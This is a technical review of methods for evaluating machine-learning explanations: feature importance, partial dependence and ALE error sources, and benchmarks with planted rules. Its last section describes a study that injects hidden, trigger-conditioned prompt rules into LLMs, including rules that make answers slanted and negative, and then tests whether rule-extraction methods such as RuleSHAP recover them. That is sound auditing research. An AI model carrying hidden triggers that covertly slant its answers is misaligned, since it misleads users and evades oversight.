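A global ranking can also mislead when different features matter for different records. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a constructed dataset that has two features and two equally large clusters of points. The first feature separates the two outcome classes in one cluster, and the second feature separates them in the other. The correct explanation for each point is the feature that matters in its cluster.

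They trained a neural network on these points and checked how often each explanation method identified the right feature. They also made the boundary between the classes increasingly jagged, retraining the network on each of 50 random versions at every level of jaggedness. SAGE had low accuracy because it is a global method and gives the same answer for every point, so with two equal clusters it can be right for only half of the points. Integrated gradients, a local method that uses the network's internals, was the most accurate.

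SAGE's answer may still be correct for the dataset as a whole, because both features are equally useful overall and two equal scores would describe that accurately. But it is a mistake to apply the ranking to individual records. If 90% of the patients in a medical dataset belonged to one group, a global ranking could correctly put that group's main risk factor first and be wrong about the other 10%.

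If the analyst knows the groups, computing a separate ranking for each one solves the problem. If not, local explanations can help find them. Hill and colleagues propose a measure of how much a method's explanations vary from record to record. In their data, the correct explanations varied a great deal, and the most accurate method came closest to matching that amount of variation. An analyst with real data doesn't know the correct amount, so they can't use the measure to confirm that variation in the explanations reflects the data.

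### What simulations cannot show about real data

A simulation can show that a method sometimes fails, but the failure rate it measures applies only to the mix of datasets its designer chose. A third of the 81 datasets contain an exact copy of a feature, and removing those datasets or adding more like them would probably change how many explanations score badly. Nobody has a random sample of real problems with known formulas, so no simulation can provide the probability that a particular importance ranking for hotel or patient data is wrong.

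The data in these studies are also unusually clean. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use only normally distributed features with no missing values, and they list categorical features, missing data and uneven noise for future work. Simulated records come directly from the intended population, so the tests leave out problems like the one in the heart data, where the way patients entered the study distorted the effect of age. The designer also usually gives the model every feature in the formula, but real data may lack an important cause, and features correlated with it then receive some of its importance.

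Making the simulation resemble a real dataset helps with some of this. A researcher can copy the distributions and correlations of the real features, as XAI-Bench allows, but must still supply a formula for the outcome. The natural choice is a model fitted to the real data. The reference answer then describes that model, and another model that fits the data equally well could give a different answer.

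## Simulated data: do effect curves match?

Simulations can test effect curves as well as importance rankings. The researcher calculates the true curve from the formula that generated the data, computes another curve from a model trained on that data, and measures the distance between the two. But partial dependence and ALE can have different true curves for the same feature, and neither has to match the average outcomes in the data.

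### Computing the two curves

Let f̂ be the trained model, x a value of the feature of interest, and zᵢ the values of all the other features in record i. With n records, partial dependence is

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f̂(x, zᵢ).

For ALE, suppose that K intervals cover the feature's range, with boundaries b₀ < b₁ < … < b_K. If interval k contains n_k records, the height of the curve at boundary b_m is

ALE(b_m) = Σₖ (1/n_k) Σᵢ [f̂(b_k, zᵢ) − f̂(b_{k−1}, zᵢ)],

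where k runs from 1 to m and the inner sum covers only the records in interval k. The analyst then usually shifts the curve up or down so that its average is zero, a step known as centring.

Partial dependence and ALE can give different curves that both describe the model correctly. Suppose a model multiplies two features, x₁ and x₂, and the data are the four records (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The average x₂ is 2.5, so the partial dependence curve for x₁ rises by 2.5 per unit everywhere. ALE instead averages x₂ within intervals of x₁. With intervals from 0.5 to 2.5 and from 2.5 to 4.5, those averages are 1.5 and 3.5, so the ALE curve rises by 1.5 per unit in the first interval and 3.5 per unit in the second.

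### The true curve and the raw pattern

The true curve is the estimand that Molnar and colleagues defined for partial dependence, the same operation applied to the true function f over the whole population. For ALE, the sum over intervals becomes an integral of the average slope:

PD_f(x) = E[f(x, Z)]

ALE_f(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = t] dt − constant,

where Z stands for the other features and the integral runs from the lowest value of x₁ up to x.

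A feature's true curve can differ from the average outcome at each value of the feature. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.8. When x₁ is one unit higher, x₂ is 0.8 higher on average, so the average outcome is 1.8 higher. True partial dependence rises by only 1, because it averages over the same distribution of x₂ at every value of x₁. True ALE also rises by 1, because raising x₁ by one unit while holding x₂ fixed always raises y by 1.

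The slope of 1.8 is how much higher the outcome is, on average, among cases with one more unit of x₁. An insurer who knows only x₁ needs this number. A doctor who has measured both features needs the slope of 1, which is how much the expected outcome differs between two cases that have the same x₂ but differ by one unit in x₁. A researcher who tested a perfect model's partial dependence against average outcomes in the data would wrongly conclude that the curve was much too flat.

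In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning*, Apley and Zhu (2016) introduced ALE and proved that ALE and partial dependence both recover each feature's own curve, up to a vertical shift, when the function is a sum of one-feature curves. They call the plot of average predictions at each feature value an M plot, and they consider it "of little use for assessing the main effects" because it mixes in the effects of correlated features. Molnar and colleagues treat the same plot as a legitimate version of partial dependence, and in their heart disease example the researcher chooses it to stay true to the data. The M plot gives the 1.8, so the disagreement is about whether a feature's curve should include the effects of correlated features.

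When features interact as well as correlate, partial dependence and ALE no longer share a true curve. Take f = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9. These are the centred curves for x₁:

| x₁ | Average outcome | True partial dependence | True ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.9 | −2.0 | −0.65 |
| 0 | −1.3 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.35 |

True partial dependence is a straight line with a slope of 1 because the average of x₂ is zero. True ALE is curved. Where x₁ is −2, x₂ is typically about −1.8, and at those values raising x₁ lowers the outcome. ALE therefore falls there, while partial dependence rises.

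Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, conclude that no reliable benchmark exists for functions with interactions, and run their main tests on sums of one-feature curves. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, avoid the problem by scoring each method against its own true curve. This allows tests on any function, but it doesn't show which method's true curve an analyst should want.

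### Four sources of error

Heiß and colleagues divide the error of an effect curve into four parts. At a given value of the feature, T is the height of the true curve, C is the height the fitted model's curve would have if the analyst could average over the whole population, and Ĉ is the height she computes. The training sample, which determines the model and therefore C, varies by chance, and so do the records used for averaging, which determine how far Ĉ is from C.

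The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

E[(Ĉ − T)²] = (E[Ĉ] − T)² + Var(Ĉ).

Adding and subtracting E[C] splits the bias into two parts:

E[Ĉ] − T = (E[Ĉ] − E[C]) + (E[C] − T).

The first bracket is estimation bias and the second is model bias. They can partly cancel if their signs differ. The law of total variance splits the other term:

Var(Ĉ) = Var(E[Ĉ | f̂]) + E[Var(Ĉ | f̂)].

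The first part is model variance, which is how much the curves vary across models trained on different samples. The second is estimation variance, which is how much the curves vary when the model is fixed and only the records used for averaging change.

Molnar and colleagues had already split the error of C for partial dependence into bias and variance. They also proved that if a learning algorithm is right on average at every point, its partial dependence is right on average too. The 2026 paper works out the error from averaging over a finite sample, extends the analysis to ALE, and examines the effect of reusing the training data.

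| Source of error | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | The model's own bias, averaged over the other features | Bias in the model's local changes, added up along the feature |
| Estimation bias | None on holdout data | Wide intervals and empty intervals |
| Model variance | At most the average variance of the predictions | Limited by the variance of the local changes |
| Estimation variance | Falls as 1/n | Depends on the number of records in each interval |

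Holdout data are records that the learning algorithm did not use. The proof that partial dependence has no estimation bias does not apply to training data, because the model depends on the records that the analyst averages over.

The estimation variance of partial dependence equals the variance of f̂(x, zᵢ) across records, divided by n. Without interactions, the model is a sum g(x) + h(z), so each record has the same curve g, moved up or down by h(zᵢ). A different sample changes only the height of the average curve, and centring removes that change, so the estimation variance of the centred curve is zero. With an interaction, the records' curves have different shapes, so the shape of their average depends on which records are in the sample. For the function in the previous table, the centred curve of a single record is x₁(1 + x₂), so the estimation variance is x₁²/n, or 0.004 at x₁ = 2 with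 1,000 records.

ALE is more sensitive to sample size because each step of the curve averages over only the records in one interval, which is n/K records if n records fall evenly into K intervals. In a smooth model, the change across an interval shrinks as the interval narrows, which offsets the smaller number of records. But a decision tree's predictions jump at each split, and the jump stays the same size however narrow the interval is. ALE curves for tree-based models should therefore be especially noisy when there are few records per interval.

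### Results from three simulated settings

Heiß and colleagues tested this analysis on three formulas. The first is the function in the table above, with a correlation of 0.9. The second, a standard test function called Friedman1, is

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

with independent uniform features. The third comes from physics and gives the combined amplitude of two waves. Each setting also includes two features that are not in the formula, and the noise has a fifth of the outcome's standard deviation.

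They used XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth functions of single features and pairs of features. They prepared a well-tuned and a deliberately overfitted version of each, with either 1,250 or 10,000 records, and repeated every combination 30 times with new data.

They also compared three ways of using the records. In the first, they trained the model on all of them and computed the curve on the same records. In the second, they trained on 80% and computed the curve on the other 20%, the validation set. The third was five-fold cross-validation, which repeats that split five times so that each record is in the validation set once, and averages the five curves.

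The next table shows the mean squared errors for x₁ in the correlated setting, for well-tuned models and 1,250 records.

| Model and curve | Training data | Validation data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, partial dependence | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| GAM, ALE | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
| XGBoost, partial dependence | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| XGBoost, ALE | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

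The choice of model and curve matters far more here than the choice of data. The true partial dependence curve has a variance of about 1, and XGBoost's error is more than a quarter of that. On validation data, nearly all of the error is squared bias (0.54² = 0.29). Partial dependence requires predictions for rare combinations of x₁ and x₂, and boosted trees extrapolate badly. The GAM, a sum of smooth terms of the right kind, does much better. ALE uses predictions close to the observed combinations, and its error with XGBoost on training data is about 1% of the true ALE curve's variance.

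More data helped only a little. With 10,000 records, XGBoost's partial dependence still had a validation error of 0.18, compared with 0.005 for ALE. The overfitted version predicted new cases less well, but its partial dependence error was smaller for x₁ (0.10) and larger for x₂ (0.27 compared with 0.12). So when features are strongly correlated, a model that predicts real records better doesn't necessarily have a more accurate partial dependence curve.

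### Training data, holdout data or cross-validation

Some practitioners prefer training data for computing effect curves because there are more records, and others prefer holdout data because a model may have memorized its training records. In these simulations, Heiß and colleagues found no systematic extra bias from training data, even for overfitted models. They conclude that using training data is safe in practice and often preferable.

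The likely reason is that neither curve uses the recorded outcomes. Permutation importance compares predictions with outcomes, so a model that has memorized those outcomes looks more accurate than it is. An effect curve only averages predictions, mostly for rows that the analyst has altered, so memorized noise affects it less. The validation estimates were also at a disadvantage because the model was trained on 20% fewer records and the curve averaged over 80% fewer.

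The second handicap is serious for ALE. The simulation used about 100 intervals, so a validation set of 250 records averages 2.5 per interval and leaves about 8% of the intervals empty. With all 1,250 records, there are about 12 per interval and almost none are empty.

Cross-validation mainly reduced variance. The next table gives the total variance of the curves for x₁ in the Friedman1 setting, using XGBoost and 1,250 records.

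| Model and curve | Training data | Validation data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, partial dependence | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Overfitted, partial dependence | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| Tuned, ALE | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| Overfitted, ALE | 1.025 | 4.660 | 0.657 |

Cross-validation averages five models, which helps most when individual models vary a lot, as overfitted ones do. Compared with using the training data, it cut the variance of partial dependence by almost half for the overfitted model but by only about an eighth for the tuned one. On validation data, estimation variance made up about 13% of the total variance for the overfitted model's partial dependence and about two-thirds for its ALE.

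Cross-validation did not solve the problem of sparse intervals. In the correlated setting, tuned XGBoost had an ALE error of 0.0315 with cross-validation and 0.0162 with training data. Variance was slightly lower with cross-validation, so the higher error comes from bias. Each of the five curves uses only 250 records, and averaging them doesn't remove a bias they share. A cross-validated curve also describes the average of five models instead of the one in use, which suits a scientist studying the data but not an auditor checking a particular model.

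The zero-variance result for features without interactions was less clear in practice. The feature x₄ has no interactions in the Friedman1 formula, but the partial dependence of the overfitted XGBoost model had about the same estimation variance for x₄ as for x₁, which does interact. The result depends on whether the fitted model contains interactions, and boosted trees can learn interactions that aren't in the data-generating process. When the researchers applied partial dependence directly to the true formula, the error for x₄ was negligible at every sample size.

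The study uses only four to seven features per setting and two types of model. Some of its variance estimates for ALE are also unstable. In a few cases, the estimate of the estimation variance exceeded that of the total variance, which is impossible for the true values.

### When correlation favours ALE

The usual advice, repeated in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), is to use partial dependence for independent features and ALE for correlated ones. Chang and Chang's experiment tests this advice in a setting where both methods have the same true curves. They generated data from six functions, each a sum of one-feature curves, with 100 records per feature. They then trained a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training records.

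Partial dependence had a smaller error than ALE for all six functions when the features were independent, for three at "low" dependence, and for two at "high" dependence. These labels are misleading, because the way the data were generated implies a correlation between the first feature and each of the others of about 0.94 at "low" dependence and about 0.985 at "high". Partial dependence still did better for some functions at these extreme correlations, probably because averaging over every record makes it less variable. The study didn't test moderate correlations, so it can't show at what correlation ALE starts to do better.

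At a correlation of 0.94, partial dependence also showed a clear upward trend for a feature that was not in the formula. ALE reduced this false trend, but its curves varied more from one dataset to the next.

ALE's accuracy also depends on the number of intervals. Chang and Chang applied ALE to a known function that changes sharply just outside the region containing the data. The average error was 80 with one interval, 10 with five, 4.6 with ten, and about 5 with 20 or 40. Wide intervals move records far from their real values, which causes the extrapolation that ALE is meant to avoid. Heiß and colleagues computed the true curves with the same intervals as the estimates, so their simulation leaves out most of this error.

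Chang and Chang propose a different way to measure the slope within each interval. Their method makes a prediction at every corner of a small cube around the record, instead of one at each edge of the interval, and fits a slope to the results. It had a smaller error than ALE in all 18 combinations of function and dependence. But the cube has 2ᵖ corners for p features, so with 20 features the method as described would need over a million predictions per record.

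### What a confidence band covers

Confidence bands from retrained models, like those in the school grades example, account for a curve's variance but not its bias. Molnar and colleagues tested bands based on 15 retrained models. When each model was trained on fresh data, the 95% bands contained their target about 95% of the time. With a single dataset, the analyst has to use overlapping training samples, so the models are too similar. The uncorrected partial dependence bands then contained their target only 33–59% of the time.

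A correction for the overlap raised this to 80–98%. The correction adds the ratio of test records to training records to the factor 1/15 in the variance formula. With 63.2% of the records used for training, this makes the bands about three times as wide. Molnar and colleagues recommend using the correction with 10 to 20 retrained models, because more models make the bands too narrow again.

These bands are meant to cover the average curve over retrained models, which can be far from the true curve. For the tuned XGBoost model in the correlated setting above, the partial dependence of x₁ had a standard deviation of about 0.11 and a typical bias of 0.54, so a narrow, correctly calibrated band could still miss the true curve along most of its length.

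### Deliberate changes to the data or the model

Random sampling can move a curve, and so can someone who deliberately alters the records used for averaging, even if the model stays the same. In *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) proved that altering the records can change partial dependence by at most 2B × d, where B is the largest absolute prediction and d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

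For predicted probabilities, the limit can be halved, because partial dependence is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, and replacing 10% of the records can move it by at most 0.1. ALE and the M plot use only the records near one value of the feature, so if an interval contains 1% of the data, replacing that 1% can change everything the method uses there. The limit for ALE also depends on how steep the model is, and it grows along the feature because errors accumulate. This limit isn't useful for decision trees, because their predictions jump and so have no maximum slope.

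A change in the curve is not always a distortion, because a real change in the population can change the true curve too. In one of their examples, the model predicts 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For any positive x₁, partial dependence is the share of cases with a positive x₂. That share is 0.5 if x₂ is uniform between −1 and 1, and 0.75 if x₂ is uniform between −1 and 3.

Baniecki and colleagues also tried to distort the curves of neural networks trained on three datasets, using either random noise or a search for the most damaging changes. The search could change the curves drastically in most cases on the Pima diabetes data, but it often had little effect on a synthetic dataset. On average, partial dependence was harder to distort than the M plot. This experiment did not include ALE.

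In a second experiment, they kept the data fixed and added random noise to the networks' weights, one layer at a time, on six datasets. ALE changed much less than partial dependence or the M plot. They count this against ALE, because an explanation that is faithful to the model should change when the model does. If the curve barely changes after such damage, an auditor could miss a serious fault.

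ALE's stability in that experiment does not carry over to other models. In the Friedman1 simulation by Heiß and colleagues, the overfitted XGBoost model's ALE curve for x₁ had a model variance of 0.43 on training data, about five times that of its partial dependence curve. Much of the difference is probably because the networks, unlike boosted trees, are smooth. The studies also changed the models in different ways. The earlier experiment damaged the networks' weights, while Heiß and colleagues retrained their model on new records.

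## Known models: transparent formulas and planted rules

In the simulations so far, the researchers wrote the formula that generated the data and trained a model to learn it. Researchers can also use a model whose rules they already know, either by choosing one simple enough to read or by altering one to follow a rule they wrote. The ground truth then comes from the model, so they don't need to know what process generated the data.

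Comparing an explanation with a known model tests fidelity. It tests data consistency only if the data follow the same rule as the model.

### Reading the answer from a transparent model

The simplest known models are transparent ones, or glass boxes, such as small decision trees and linear regressions. The researcher explains one as if it were a black box and compares the explanation with the model itself. But they still have to turn the model into a list of important features, and the obvious ways of doing that can be wrong.

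The usual list of features that a decision tree uses for a record contains every feature on the record's path through the tree. Suppose a tree checks whether patients over 50 have cholesterol above 240, but predicts disease either way. Cholesterol is on these patients' path, but changing it would not change the predicted class.

Features in a linear regression are usually ranked by the size of their coefficients. Recording age in decades instead of years makes its coefficient ten times as large, so the ranking depends on the units unless the researcher standardizes the features first. If the features are independent, the Shapley value that SHAP assigns to age is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's age and the average age, so it is zero for a patient of average age, however large the coefficient is. In tests on tabular data that used such rankings, SHAP agreed with decision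 trees much better than with regressions, and the difference between Shapley values and coefficients is a likely reason.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) avoids the problem by comparing contributions, the amounts that add up to a prediction. It uses models that are sums of terms, each involving one or more features. Take the model F = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ and a record with the values 1, 2 and 3. The two terms contribute 2 and 6, which is the correct answer. But most explainers return one number per feature, so the researcher has to match three numbers to two terms. The procedure has four steps.

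1. Compute the value of each term of the model for the record.
2. Convert the explainer's numbers to contributions. LIME's coefficients apply to standardized features, so the researcher divides each one by the feature's standard deviation and multiplies it by the feature's value. SHAP measures from the average prediction, so the researcher adds back each term's average contribution. If x₁ averages 0.4, SHAP gives it 1.2, and adding back 0.8 restores the 2.
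3. Link each term of the model to every number in the explanation that shares a feature with it. Terms and numbers that are connected form a group. Here x₁ forms one group with 2x₁, and x₂ and x₃ form another with x₂x₃.
4. Add up the contributions in each group, once for the model and once for the explanation, and measure the distance between the two lists of totals.

This procedure doesn't test how an explanation divides credit within a group. If x₂ and x₃ are independent and average zero, SHAP gives them 3 each, but an explanation that gave them 10 and −4 would score just as well. If one term used all the features, any explanation with the right total would get a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second score, based on the Jaccard index between the features in linked terms. It is 1 when every term has its own match. In the example, it is 1 for the first group and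 0.5 for the second, averaging 0.75.

The test covered 2,000 synthetic formulas and models fitted to four real datasets. The fitted models were trained on all the records because the test doesn't depend on how well they predict new cases. On the synthetic formulas, every explainer's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. On the three tabular datasets, SHAP's cosine distance from the correct contributions was at most 0.003, where 0 means identical proportions. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

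SHAP does well partly because of how the test is built. When a model is a sum of terms, the exact values that the usual interventional SHAP gives the features in a group always add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Adding back the average gives the reference answer, so only approximation error can lower SHAP's score. The test is a good check on that approximation but weak evidence that SHAP's definition of importance is better than other definitions.

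The result for partial dependence is also hard to interpret. Carmichael and Scheirer took each feature's contribution for a record from the height of the feature's curve at the record's value. The resulting distances on the tabular datasets were between 0.28 and 0.82. Apley and Zhu proved that partial dependence recovers the curves in a sum of one-feature terms up to a vertical shift, so the error must come from interactions, the shift, or interpolation between points on the curve. On the Boston housing data, nearly all the terms had their own match, yet the distances were about 0.3. This suggests that much of the error there is in the height of the curves, not their shape.

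The synthetic averages also cover different formulas for different explainers, because SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas and LIME for only 39%, mostly the simpler ones. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that an explainer that fails on these models shouldn't be expected to work on black boxes, which usually have more interactions. But an explainer that passes on a simple sum could still fail on a neural network.

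### A reference for a single prediction

Many synthetic benchmarks use one importance score per feature for the whole dataset. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) argue that these scores are unsuitable for testing local methods, because a feature's effect can vary from record to record. They also distinguish the truth about the data-generating process from the truth about the model, and their framework tests explanations only against the truth about the model.

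Their tabular example has three features between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

is above 0.6, and 0 otherwise. A global reference would rank the features by their weights, with x₁ first. But a sine curve flattens near its peak, so x₁ has almost no effect on a record where it is already close to 1. The table gives three ways to divide the importance in one such record, calculated from the sum itself.

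| Feature | Value | Share by weight | Share by effect of lowering the feature by 0.01 | Share by contribution, measured from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

As with Hill and colleagues' two clusters, the global ranking is still correct for the dataset as a whole. The effect of lowering a feature by 0.01, averaged over that feature's full range, is exactly proportional to the feature's weight.

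Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the small decrease as their reference, but they compute it from the trained model:

g_j = f(x) − f(x with feature j lowered by one level).

Each feature can take only 101 evenly spaced values, and the training data cover their combinations, so the lowered record could still have appeared in training. This isn't guaranteed for real data with dependent features. The reference describes whatever the model does, so it is valid for inaccurate models too. The researchers used this approach on a nearly perfect neural network for the tabular data, with an F₁ score of 0.98, and in another experiment on a time-series model with an F₁ score of only 0.63.

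An explanation's score is the sum, over all features, of the smaller of the two shares, so identical explanations score 1. On the tabular data, the gradient scored 0.980. LORE, which learns rules around a single record, scored 0.784, KernelSHAP scored 0.601 and LIME scored 0.560.

The gradient's high score is unsurprising because the gradient is the slope of the model's output along each feature, and lowering a feature by 0.01 measures almost the same thing. KernelSHAP compares the record with one in which the features are zero. In the table, the shares measured from zero are correct by their own definition, but they would score only about 0.30 against the shares for a small decrease. Some of the low scores may therefore come from comparing the effects of different changes to the features, rather than from the significant limitations in current methods that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues infer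 from their results.

### Rules planted in the training data

Transparent models are usually simpler than the models that need explaining. To test explanations of a complex model, researchers can generate or alter its training data according to a known rule and hope that the model learns that rule.

In an early paper, *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues wrote equations for accepting or rejecting loan applications, generated 54 applications, and trained two neural networks that classified all 54 correctly. They used the same applications for training and testing, so the networks could have memorized the answers without learning the equations. The researchers then ran the last steps of LIME on the reference data to give the reference the same format as LIME's explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that this makes the test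 depend on LIME and assumes that LIME is correct.

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) checked that the model had learned the planted rule before they scored any explanation. They used reviews of films, phones and books, labelled positive or negative. In each run, they picked two words at random and gave all the training reviews that contained them the label that was less common among those reviews. They trained a model on the altered data and continued only if it agreed with the planted rule on at least 90% of the affected reviews in a separate test set. Agreement averaged 95%. An explanation's score was the share of the two planted words that it listed among its top features.

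The altered data and the model follow nearly the same rule, so this test covers both data consistency and fidelity. Tan and colleagues similarly added an artificial bump to bicycle rental data, and other researchers plant watermarks in images.

The simplest explainer did best on most of the black-box models. At each step, it removes the word whose absence changes the prediction most. LIME and SHAP did better on decision trees. Sippy and colleagues warn that their rules, which depend only on whether certain words are present, may suit the simple method.

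As with the loan rules about age and state, agreement can't show which features the model uses. If "battery" and "charger" always appeared together, a model might learn a planted "battery" rule as a rule about "charger", and an explanation that correctly named "charger" would lose points. Sippy and colleagues therefore use the scores only to compare explainers, and repeat the test with different words. They calculate that the chance of one explainer scoring unfairly lower than another in all n runs is 1/4ⁿ. But the average score can be unfair even if only some of the runs are. They used five runs for each model and dataset, and under the same assumptions two equally good explainers would tie after five runs only about 25% of the time. The practical effect was probably smaller, because the highest correlation between any two words in their data was 0.62.

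### Rules planted in a language model

Planting a rule in training data requires training a new model each time, but a researcher can plant one in a language model by adding instructions to the prompt. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* tests whether global explanations recover rules planted this way in five models from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

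Each model explained thousands of topics related to climate, health or gender equality, from 4,179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10,544 for the smaller Llama. Rule-extraction methods need tables of numbers, so the researcher converted both the topics and the answers into scores.

The model under test scored each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, based on its estimate of how people discuss the topic on the web. The dimensions were conceptual density, technical complication, commonality, social controversy, unambiguity, variation between regions, variation over time, interdisciplinarity, positivity, negativity and neutrality. Dividing the scores by 5 gave values from 0.2 to 1.

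Each answer received seven scores. Two were simple calculations: its length in characters and the Gunning–Fog index, which is higher for text that is harder to read. Small classifiers estimated its sentiment and subjectivity. A language model rated it for slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification.

The researcher then wrote three sets of conditional instructions. A program checked each topic's scores and added an instruction to the prompt only if its condition was true.

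| Type of rule | Condition | Instruction | Trigger–output pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | Commonality of 4 or less | Answer in one sentence; otherwise, write several paragraphs | 3 |
| Conjunctive | Commonality of 2 or less and positivity of 3 or more | Write several paragraphs; if positivity is 4 or more, also use subjective, negative framing | 5 |
| Non-convex | The conjunctive rules, plus interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5 | As above, plus convoluted language when the interdisciplinarity condition is true | 6 |

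A trigger–output pair is a condition and one of the output scores it should change. "Non-convex" means that the condition has gaps. It applies at 1, 3 and 5 but not at 2 or 4.

### How RuleFit and RuleSHAP extract rules

RuleFit, a standard rule-extraction method, first grows many small decision trees that predict one output score from the 11 topic scores. Each path through a tree becomes a candidate rule, such as "commonality at most 0.5 and positivity above 0.5". The method then builds a table X in which Xᵢⱼ is 1 if rule j applies to topic i and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, it chooses a weight wⱼ for each rule by minimizing

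½ Σᵢ (vᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼXᵢⱼ)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where vᵢ is the output score for topic i. The first part measures prediction error. The second is a penalty, known as LASSO, that pushes many weights to exactly zero and so removes those rules.

RuleSHAP, the new method in the study, uses global SHAP to direct both stages. It first computes an importance for each of the 11 dimensions. This requires the model's response to altered sets of scores, but nobody can write a topic to match 11 given scores, so RuleSHAP uses the response to the most similar real topic. It then grows trees that consider important dimensions more often. In the final stage, it changes the penalty to

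α Σⱼ |wⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε),

where ρⱼ is the average importance of the dimensions in rule j and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Rules about important dimensions therefore have a smaller penalty and are more likely to survive. RuleSHAP ranks the remaining rules by the size of their weights. RuleFit also multiplies each weight by a factor that is small when a rule applies to very few topics or nearly all of them.

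### Exact wording and equivalent behaviour

The study scores the extracted rules in two ways. The first requires an exact match, meaning that the extracted rule concerns the same output score as the planted one, uses the same dimensions and has equivalent thresholds. If the first exact match for a planted rule g is at rank r(g) in the list, its reciprocal rank is 1/r(g), or 0 if there is no match in the top k. The mean reciprocal rank, MRR@k, is the average over all the planted rules. For example, if one planted rule is matched at rank 1, another at rank 4 and a third not at all, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.42. MRR@1 is the share of planted rules matched at rank 1, which is 1/3 here.

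With 14 pairs and five models, there are 70 cases. The table gives the number of exact matches at rank 1, with MRR@1 in brackets.

| Method | Univariate | Conjunctive | Non-convex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 of 15 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 (0) |
| RuleFit | 6 of 15 (0.40) | 8 of 25 (0.32) | 8 of 30 (0.27) | 22 of 70 (0.314) |
| RuleSHAP | 10 of 15 (0.67) | 18 of 25 (0.72) | 12 of 30 (0.40) | 40 of 70 (0.571) |

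RuleSHAP found almost twice as many planted rules as RuleFit. Most of the gain came from growing trees around the important dimensions. Without that step, the number of matches fell from 40 to 13, which is fewer than RuleFit found. Without the modified penalty, it fell only to 33.

The 0.40 for non-convex rules may overstate how well RuleSHAP handles conditions with gaps, because that group includes the conjunctive rules carried over from the previous set of instructions. For GPT-4o, the top rule for answer length in the non-convex setting was "commonality at most 0.5 and positivity above 0.5", which has no gap. RuleSHAP also received full credit for the interdisciplinarity rule on GPT-4o, although a single rule made of thresholds can't describe the set 1, 3 and 5. The published matching criteria don't explain this, so the scoring may have accepted a rule that covers part of the set.

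The second score ignores the wording and asks whether the extracted rule applies to the same topics as the planted one. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of topics to which both rules apply, and TN the number to which neither applies. FP is the number to which only the extracted rule applies, and FN the number to which only the planted rule applies. The MCC is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Suppose the planted rule applies to 100 of 1,000 topics, and the extracted rule applies to 90 of those and 30 others. The two rules agree on 96% of the topics, but a rule that never applied would agree with the planted rule on 90%. The MCC corrects for this easy agreement and is 0.80.

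By this measure, the two methods were almost tied. The median MCC for the top rule was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, rising to 0.80 and 0.78 respectively with the top three rules combined. RuleSHAP was much better at stating the planted rule but hardly better at identifying the affected topics. When RuleSHAP failed to match the planted rule, it usually came close, with the right output score or direction of effect but a wrong condition or threshold.

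A rule can fail the exact test and still describe the behaviour well. For example, "uncommon and not negative" might cover nearly the same topics as "uncommon and positive". An auditor who wants to know which existing topics receive slanted answers could use either rule. The exact condition matters for removing the instruction that causes the problem, or for predicting the answer for a new topic that is neither positive nor negative. The study doesn't report an MCC for decision trees, so their score of zero on the exact test shows only that they never produced the planted wording, and one extra condition on the path is enough to prevent an exact match.

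### Do planted rules resemble learned ones?

The planted rules were unusually easy to recover in one respect, because a program outside the language model applied them using exact thresholds on the same 11 scores that the extraction methods later received. Behaviour that a model learns in training might change gradually, depend on something outside the 11 dimensions, or overlap with many other tendencies. The study acknowledges that its rules are simpler than many real cases. A method that misses 30 of 70 such rules would probably do worse on learned behaviour, but these results don't show how much worse.

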